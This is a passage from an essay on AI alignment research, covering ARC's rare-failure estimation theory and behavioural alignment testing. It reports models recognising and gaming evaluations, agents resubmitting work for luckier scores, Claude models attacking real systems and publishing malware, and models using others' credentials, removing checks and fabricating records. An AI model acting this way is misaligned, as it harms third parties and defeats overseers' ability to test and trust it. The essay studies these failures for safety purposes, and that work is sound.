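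To check whether a plausible story is actually possible, Christiano mainly adds detail until it either holds together or contradicts itself. One of his own stories failed. In it, an AI predicted events by simulating the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on, but no computer can run a simulation that detailed of a world that contains it. He then found a version without the contradiction, in which the AI's concepts are only somewhat lower-level than ours, and concluded that this one could probably happen.

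The process, which is conceptual research in Carlsmith's terms, is fast partly because the same person tells the story and judges it, but this makes some mistakes harder to discover than others. Someone may discover a failure Christiano overlooked by building the algorithm, but if he rejects a good algorithm because of an impossible story, nobody builds it, so no experiment can correct him. He revisits old stories when all his algorithms look doomed, but he concedes that the whole problem is "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has defined what makes a story plausible.

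The Center's next major problem, eliciting latent knowledge, was how to get a model to report things it knows but does not reveal in its outputs. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts security footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model might predict a normal picture while in some sense knowing it is false. The visitor who wrote the account thought the idea made philosophical sense but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models.

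### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, testers would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that a model fails on no more than one input in a billion. Even a test that large would miss some failures. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that acts catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No tester can write that input, but developers would still want to train the behaviour away.

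They also give an example of how knowing a model's structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An analyst therefore needs a good reason to believe they are independent. Three million samples can't provide one, because even two of the conditions would be very unlikely to occur together by chance in that many samples.

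*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Center, compares several ways to estimate rare events in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The transformers were small, with at most four layers, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its top prediction for the next token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the event, samples them more often than they would naturally occur, and gives each one less weight to correct for this. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activity, and uses that distribution to estimate how often the activity would be extreme enough to cause the event.

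Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running billions of samples, which is feasible for models this small. If p was the true probability and q the estimate, they scored the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero, one ten times too high scores about 1.4, and one ten times too low scores about 6.7. The heavier penalty for low estimates suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake.

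Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for the Center because importance sampling works by finding examples of the failure, so it would not help with a failure triggered only by the factors of RSA-2048.

### Matching sampling at equal cost

Neyman and colleagues write that the Center previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. Their new one is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that analysis can always do at least as well as sampling. It concerns an estimator, a procedure that receives a network's weights, a short explanation of the network's structure and an error tolerance ε. The estimator has to meet three conditions:

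1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs.
2. Its squared error is on average no larger than ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the error one would expect from that many samples.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

For example, if ε is 0.01, the estimator has to do at least as well as 10,000 random samples. In the full version, it must also answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain only the one required answer.

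Researchers can check the first two conditions by experiment or proof, but the third has no formal definition. *Competing with sampling* illustrates the third condition with an estimator that has a rough argument that a network's average output is 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator may count only the inputs it has checked, so with 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs, its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or roughly 0.0001.

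Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a rule that the estimator must never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for one component of a network. The rule exists because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that testers try. It seems perverse when a network always outputs 1, because sampling then gives the right answer. The estimator can still reach that answer if it is given an explanation of why the output is always 1. The explanation need not make sense to a person, and could be as large as the network and written in a formal language that only the estimator uses.

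Meeting the first two conditions would not be enough to solve the problem of rare failures. Suppose a network fails once in a billion inputs and the estimator has to match the accuracy of a million samples. An estimate of zero would pass, because its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸, far below the permitted 10⁻¹⁵. Neyman and colleagues expect that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The usefulness of the whole programme depends on this further conjecture.

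### Whether every regularity has an explanation

The principle is the assumption that when a network does something far too regular to be chance, a short explanation exists. Christiano turned a version of this assumption into a precise question, the no-coincidence conjecture. Aaronson states it for a network that takes a string of 2n ones and zeros and outputs n numbers. You are given the weights and told that either they are random or, for every possible input, at least one output number is positive.

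The second case would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network. If n = 10 and each output number is as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others, all ten are negative with probability 1/1,024. About 1,024 of the 2²⁰ possible inputs should then give ten negative numbers. The chance that none does is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

If the weights are random, it is easy to disprove the second case by presenting one input with all-negative outputs. Christiano conjectures that there is also a short proof in the other direction. If a network never gives all-negative outputs, some piece of evidence should let a checker efficiently confirm, with 99% confidence, that its weights aren't random. If all-negative outputs stand for a catastrophe, this would be evidence, found without trying every input, that the network's design never causes the catastrophe by accident.

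Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that a network with this property would usually have it for a reason that nobody could state briefly. Cryptographers can hide facts about a program from anyone who reads it, so it isn't obvious that such facts must have readable explanations. But he likes the question because it has an answer, and with either answer researchers would learn something about how much they can find out from a network's weights.

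Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, have worked out when the question makes sense for random networks. The calculation above treats outputs for different inputs as unrelated, but many random networks give nearly the same output whatever the input. For those networks, the two cases are usually impossible to tell apart and occasionally trivial to distinguish. Each artificial neuron applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to its input. Aaronson and Dunbar proved that, in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero when its input follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution.

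The popular activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test because its average output is about 0.4. Subtracting that average fixes the problem. The theorem doesn't answer Christiano's question, but researchers can use it to decide which networks to ask the question about.

Even if short explanations exist, developers would have to find them. In another version of the matching sampling principle, a second program tracks the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, using at most about as much computing power as the training itself. Neyman and colleagues consider doubling the computing power well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

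Aaronson discusses a related question from Eric Neyman, which is whether a long training process always has a short digest that is equally useful for studying the result. His possible counterexample comes from cryptography. Let x be a very long number that stands for the training process, and let the trained "model" be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, where N is the product of two large secret primes p and q. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a short digest, and it is enough to compute the remainder of cˣ for other numbers c. But nobody knows how to find that digest, or an equally good one, without factoring N. The example suggests that a useful explanation can exist but be too hard to find. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which concerns averages that sampling could estimate.

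### Results on random networks

The Center's clearest successes are on problems that need no explanation because nothing in them is learned. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for several of these problems, including estimating what fraction of possible true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to AI, a simple neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and applies an activation function to each result. Wu and colleagues fill the grids with random numbers, as developers do before training. They estimate the network's average output over random inputs without running the network.

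A single neuron illustrates how analysis can replace sampling. If its input follows a standard normal distribution and its activation function is ReLU, calculus gives its average output as exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are related to each other and no longer exactly normally distributed. The algorithm therefore passes a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary is made up of cumulants, which are statistics that include averages, covariances, and measures of how three or more neurons are related. Including more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but requires more computation.

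Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough error tolerances, sampling takes longer than their best algorithm by a factor proportional to n, the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, and the accuracy is averaged over random weights. The networks they tested use ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it.

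They tested networks with 256 neurons per layer, and found the true averages by running about 17 billion random inputs.

| Hidden layers | Best algorithms compared with sampling at equal computing cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling at the most detailed setting |

The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage at eight layers. It also predicts that two adjustments to the algorithm are essential. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

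To test rare events, the researchers changed the final step to output 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm used about as much computing power as drawing 5,695 samples. With the same computing power, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero when the event is rarer than 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that (about 1 in 570,000). Its errors were larger for even rarer events, but it still did better than the alternatives for events almost as rare as 1 in 57 million.

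This is good evidence that analysis can succeed where sampling fails, at least in untrained networks. The estimates are reliable only for probabilities well above one in a billion. Researchers could confirm them because the networks were small enough to run billions of times. They couldn't do this for a very rare failure in a large model, so they would have to rely on the method's record on easier cases or on a proof.

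Training selects weights for their combined effect, so estimates that treat trained weights as random can be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, following a network through training, to be much harder. In November 2025 the Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer is trained.

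### A conjecture refuted by an AI system

During 2026 the Center also tried to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal criterion. Its researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does at least slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after t samples is proportional to 1/t, so the errors add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit (to about 14 after a million terms). The researchers conjectured that a better estimator could always keep this total finite. If so, they could have asked AI systems to search for estimators with a finite total, without having to explain what "mechanistic" means.

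Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this is not always possible. They had worked on the question for about six months and were about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. Strictly, the counterexample disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false. Their results showing that several estimators achieve a finite total on particular problems still stand.

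The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake that they could have recognised beforehand. They think they should not have put so much effort into a formal problem that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving. They now spend more time on conceptual work, writing, and preparing to use more capable systems.

Their experience suggests that mistakes in theory are not always slow to surface. An AI system could refute the conjecture because the conjecture was precise, and Lean could confirm the result without anyone's judgement. If the matching sampling principle is wrong, the error could go unproven for a long time, since no counterexample can be conclusive while "mechanistic" has no definition. Hilton and colleagues say the new counterexample doesn't apply to the principle, and they treat it as only a small reason to doubt their wider programme.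 They may be right, but this is their own judgement, as it was with Christiano's stories in 2021.

### What the programme still lacks

Winer describes how the Center hopes to use its estimators. Developers would watch a network's training to detect structure as it forms, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network to lower the estimate. The estimator would have to be very robust, because training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

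As of December 2026, the Center had reported no estimator that matches sampling on a trained language model. Its method must also handle real inputs, such as people's conversations with ChatGPT, which don't follow a simple mathematical distribution. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times profile of Winer, describes an organisation of eight people and months of work on simplified networks. Winer put the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, and the chance that the Center helps to prevent a catastrophe at 1%. These are personal guesses, but they fit what the interviewer Rob Wiblin said when introducing lectures by Christiano. Wiblin called the Center's work a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

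Estimating how often a model fails also requires a definition of failure. Neyman and colleagues suggest building a "catastrophe detector" from existing AI models, but a more capable model might fool it. The estimator would then accurately measure how often the detector raises an alarm, which could differ from how often the model causes a catastrophe. Winer's list of missing pieces includes a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. The function could be arbitrarily slow to compute.

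## Testing alignment through behaviour

Researchers who study alignment by experiment choose a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure, and count how often a model does it. They don't need a mathematical function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, which the Alignment Research Center still lacks. Aaronson credited experiments with almost all of the recent progress in alignment, so both testing and theory are ways to study alignment, and testing is not only for measuring capability.

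### Building and scoring a test

In an alignment test, the model can usually behave either well or badly, and testers record which it does, whereas in a capability evaluation they help the model to succeed. In one alignment test that OpenAI describes, the model gets an impossible software task and fails if it submits its work with a false claim that the task is done. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, testers repeat each scenario and report how often the model fails.

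In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) score some tests with a fixed rule, such as checking whether an answer matches the correct one. A language model grades free-text answers. For tasks with many steps, the grade depends on the whole transcript.

A grader's mistakes distort the measured rate of lying. Suppose a grader catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If it flags 5% of a model's answers, the true rate of lying, x, satisfies 0.9x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.05, so x is about 3.4%. The grader would flag 2% of answers from a model that never lied, so this test could hardly distinguish that model from one that lies once in 10,000 answers.

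To learn that a grader catches 90% of lies, researchers need lies they already know about. One source is a "model organism", a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study because it is easy to work with. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, researchers use such models to find out how easily a fault arises and how well a proposed fix works. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values them as "a testing ground for iteration".

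Model organisms can also be used to measure how reliably a team finds faults. If the team finds the planted fault in 17 of 20 models, it can estimate how often it misses one. Barnett and Thiergart found that capability testing lacked such an estimate. The team's estimate holds only for faults like the planted ones, and a fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

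In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents did alignment research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores before they tried again. The rules forbade them to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the tests.

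For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method makes no progress on any one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

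The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, while Chen and colleagues claim only that the fixes "largely" preserved them. A method could still pass this check if it caused a small loss, or a large loss in an ability that nobody measured.

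The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. To check whether the agents had only found ways to raise those particular scores, Chen and colleagues added a benchmark that the agents never saw, and audits with Petri, a tool that simulates adversarial conversations to look for bad behaviour. The top methods beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did so in almost all of the Petri audits. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. A single benchmark was therefore a poor measure of the failure it was named for, and several from different sources measured it better.

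As a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 researchers for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. After an average of about six hours of searching, the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and that six human proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' best method with the average human proposal; it did 20% better than the best one.

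Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent tried to exploit this chance variation by resubmitting the same model for a luckier score.

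The scoring rules also made it hard for a single attempt to succeed. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits of the ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. The audits covered only those ten failures, so the early version may have been further behind the released model in overall alignment.

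Alignment researchers who have a score they can trust can get feedback after as little as half an hour of training and a test, but much of the field has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents working on problems that are hard to supervise could produce convincing research with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such problems.

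### How often models recognise a test

A model may also score well because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness by reading the model's written reasoning or examining its internal activity.

An early measurement comes from work first published in September 2025, in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, studied a version of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reports that the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training that was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

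More recent figures are higher. The LessWrong user cheema relays the figures from Anthropic's system card, the report released with Claude Mythos 5.2, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of research on the subject, gives a figure for the earlier Mythos Preview. Hsu and Arnesen studied six models both in a safety test and in real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the models' rates.

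| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| o3 in alignment tests, during one stage of training | Written reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 2%, rising to 20.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests | Internal signs that the model considers it may be in a test | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's audits | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice | 32% |
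| Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's audits | Same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's audits | Same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's audits | Same | 43% |
| Six models in one OpenAI safety test | Written reasoning that mentions being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models in comparable real use | Same | 4.6% to 23.5% |

These rates do not form a single trend, because the researchers counted different things. Counts based on written reasoning miss any awareness that the model doesn't put into words. The four figures from Anthropic's audits include only transcripts in which a judge model found that awareness had affected the tested model's behaviour, so they leave out cases where the model noticed the test but didn't act differently.

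### Whether recognition changes the result

How misleading a test is depends on which scenarios the model recognises as tests, as well as how often it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs, recognises the test in 43% of them and always behaves well when it does. All the misbehaviour occurs in the other 57% of runs, where the rate is 2%/0.57, or about 3.5%. If the model recognised the test in 80% of runs and still misbehaved in 2% overall, the rate in the rest would be 10%. These figures estimate the rate of misbehaviour in use only if the model recognises tests at random. If it mainly recognises the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, the true rate could be much higher.

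Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They tested whether agents respect warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other direction.

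Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. So a model can fail an alignment test because it has misunderstood what the testers want. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases with real ones only approximately, and their sample of six models is small.

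There is also evidence that tests can make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to one task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

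Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards. Cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for both models reports how common awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Without knowing the direction of the effect, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the card's results up or down.

### Two policies that pass the same test

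Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently outside it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this limit as a theorem. Let a history h be a record of what an agent has seen and done so far, and let H_E be the finite set of histories that can occur in a test. A policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of each action a after the history h, where z is any information the agent has that is correlated with being in the test. The theorem has three assumptions:

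1. The testers observe behaviour only on histories in H_E.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on z.
3. Two of the possible policies agree on every history in H_E but differ on some history outside it.

It follows that no test limited to H_E can distinguish those two policies.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent on a grid that has to reach a goal without touching lava. The testers use 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails along a bridge, but only half of the layouts in real use have them.

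| Layout | In the test? | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge with guardrails | Yes | Safe path | Safe path |
| Bridge without guardrails | No | Safe path | Shortcut through the lava |

The proof compares how likely each policy is to produce a given test record. This probability is the product of the probabilities of everything the testers show the agent and every action it takes in response. Policies A and B give each action in the test the same probability, so the two products are equal. The record is therefore not evidence for either policy over the other, however many layouts with guardrails the testers add.

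The test can still be useful. Suppose that beforehand the testers give A a probability of 50%, B 10%, and a third policy, C, 40%. C falls into the lava in 1% of layouts with guardrails, so it would get through 1,000 of them safely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A clean result nearly rules out C and raises the probability of A to 83% and of B to 17%. The testers then have good reason to be more confident in A, but A is still five times as likely as B, as it was before the test.

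The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, which states that two such policies exist. The second assumption makes the third more plausible, but the proof does not otherwise need it. One could equally imagine a pocket calculator that is right about every sum anyone has tried and wrong about another, but people trust calculators because they know how engineers build them. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce B instead of A, which is the important question for an AI system. The theorem about power-seeking left a similar question open.

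Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result" and does not make behavioural tests uninformative. Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, based on the small open model Llama-3.2-3B, to have a policy like B. The trained model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. Like other model organisms, it shows that such a policy is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

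A further result in the paper limits how much an agent's behaviour can differ between a test and use. Let I be the information, measured in natural units, that the agent's observations give it about whether it is in a test or in use. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). Suppose a single clue would let an agent guess correctly 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, so an action that never occurs in the test can occur in at most about 10% of cases in use. If the agent could guess correctly 75% of the time, the limit would be about 51%.

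This result supports making tests as much like real use as possible. The information includes every difference between the two, even an innocent one such as a different mix of tasks. But realistic tests are getting harder to make. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests, and that a test realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next.

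### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem assumes that testers see only behaviour. If policies A and B compute their actions differently, researchers who can look inside the system might still be able to distinguish them.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents being tested and suppressing it during behavioural audits. In an online comment, Ivanov quotes the system card's finding that this moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Such behaviour became more common than in Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 without any suppression, but remained less common than in Sonnet 4.5. Random changes to the internal activity had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come only from disrupting the model. The ordinary audits had apparently made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was. The model may also represent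 being tested in other ways, so the full effect could be larger.

A model's written reasoning can also provide evidence, but it is often ambiguous. One of OpenAI's scenarios tests whether a model will falsify logs. An experimental version of o3 took misaligned actions in 95.2% of runs, and by the time OpenAI released o3, the rate had fallen to 0.7%. Over the same period, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about being graded or watched fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may still have been behaving well because it thought it was being graded or watched, without writing that down. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which.

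### Evidence from outside the test

In real use, a model encounters situations that its testers left out. Anthropic learned of one in 2026, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope.

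Anthropic first said, in July, that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Its researchers later tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original record and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic dropped its first explanation within months and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning about the evidence. Experiments on behaviour can therefore count failures and also test explanations for them.

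Anthropic also built new tests from the incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI did something similar after incidents with a model designed to work for long periods. It paused internal use of the model, turned the failures into tests, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This result is more persuasive than a high score alone because it connects the score to behaviour outside the test.

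Monitoring real use also has gaps. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents and found none as severe. An automated scan first picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, so the result depends on how well both the scan and Claude recognise a problem. Anthropic's earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four known incidents. Monitoring also provides evidence only after a model has had the chance to do harm.

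Ordinary tests before release find serious faults. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes adversarial audits as one of the company's main methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. In these audits, AI agents use large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that the audits have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

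These discoveries show that current models often misbehave where testers can see it. They don't contradict the theorem, since a model that followed policy B would have passed the same tests.

### What a failure and a pass each support

If the scoring is correct, a failed alignment test shows that the model will behave badly in at least some conditions, much as one success establishes a lower bound on capability. That can justify delaying a release, even though the failure does not show how often the behaviour would occur in real use. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied failed less often in comparable real use than in the test. A failure also does not show its cause, which could be a harmful tendency, poor judgement or a misunderstanding of the task.

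Failure rates are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting how they will behave in ordinary use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A difference that large is strong evidence that the two models behave differently in those scenarios, but the 0.8% rate is much weaker evidence of how often GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in ordinary use.

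A passed test supports the claim that the tested failure is rare in conditions like those of the test. How low a failure rate it supports depends on the number of independent trials and the accuracy of the grader. A pass is also evidence against any policy that would probably have failed, such as policy C. It does not establish that the model is aligned, because it does not change the relative odds of policies A and B. Changing those odds requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how training shapes behaviour, measurements of the model's internals, or a record of its behaviour in use.

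Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and the commentator thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audits, so clean audits alone could not justify that rating. Outsiders are starting to examine such evidence too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project, agreed in November 2026, to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

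A pass is even weaker evidence about future models. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models are not really superhuman. People can still read a transcript and recognise most of the failures they are looking for. With a much more capable model, they might pass a harmful action because they could not see what was wrong with it.

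## Whether the gap between testing and theory is a real asymmetry

If testing has a general advantage over theory, we should see it in how researchers find mistakes in the eight pieces of research and in what claims the results can support.

| Case | What reveals an error | How soon | What counts as success | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | New tasks and outside reanalysis | Weeks for a score, ten months for faulty tasks | Passing automatic checks on tasks with known human times | The model can do at least this much on tasks like these |
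| Help for novices in biology | A trial in a real laboratory | Over a year | More novices finish with a model than without | Mid-2025 models probably didn't raise the average novice's success more than 2.6-fold |
| Safeguards against misuse | One working jailbreak | Hours to weeks | Attackers fail and ordinary requests get through | These attackers failed with this much effort |
| Robustness to altered images | A stronger attack, or a flaw in a proof | Within the year for most of the nine uncertified defences | The right label, with a certificate | No change within the radius alters this image's label, at 99.9% confidence |
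| Power-seeking theorem | Careful reading, and examples that expose a poor definition | Years | A correct proof whose premises fit real systems | Avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, given the required symmetry |
| Debate | Trials with people, and specialists reading the proofs | One to two years | A correct proof, and more accurate judges | Honesty is the better strategy on average, if arguments are stable |
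| Estimates of rare failures | Billions of samples, or a counterexample | About six months for the refuted conjecture | Smaller errors than sampling at equal cost | Analysis beats sampling on some random networks |
| Alignment tests | Failed tests, and incidents in real use | Hours for a score, months for a situation nobody tested | A named failure becomes rarer, including on hidden tests | This failure is rare in conditions like those tested |

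The test-based methods in the table do not do better in every column. The supposed gap combines four differences: how fast researchers correct mistakes, whether something other than their own judgement reveals those mistakes, how general their claims are, and how closely what they check matches what they want.

### How quickly mistakes come to light

Testing looks fastest when one observation can refute a claim, but it is unfair to compare such cases with disputes over definitions. A red teamer, who only has to show that a filter failed, can do so in an afternoon. Critics of the power-seeking theorem had to show that a definition was a poor one, and they were still finding new problems with the theorem's interpretation seven years after it appeared.

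It is fairer to compare the two methods one question at a time, starting with whether a result is correct on its own terms. Testers can rerun a model within a week or two, while specialists took about a year to find the mistake in the prover-estimator theorem. A computer can check a proof quickly once someone has written it in Lean, so this difference in speed could disappear.

Testing still seems to be faster at showing whether those terms capture what people care about, perhaps by a factor of a few. With METR and the laboratory trial, this took about a year each, while it took two years for anyone to notice the unrealistic premise in the first debate theorem. But these are only a handful of cases, and they weren't chosen to be representative.

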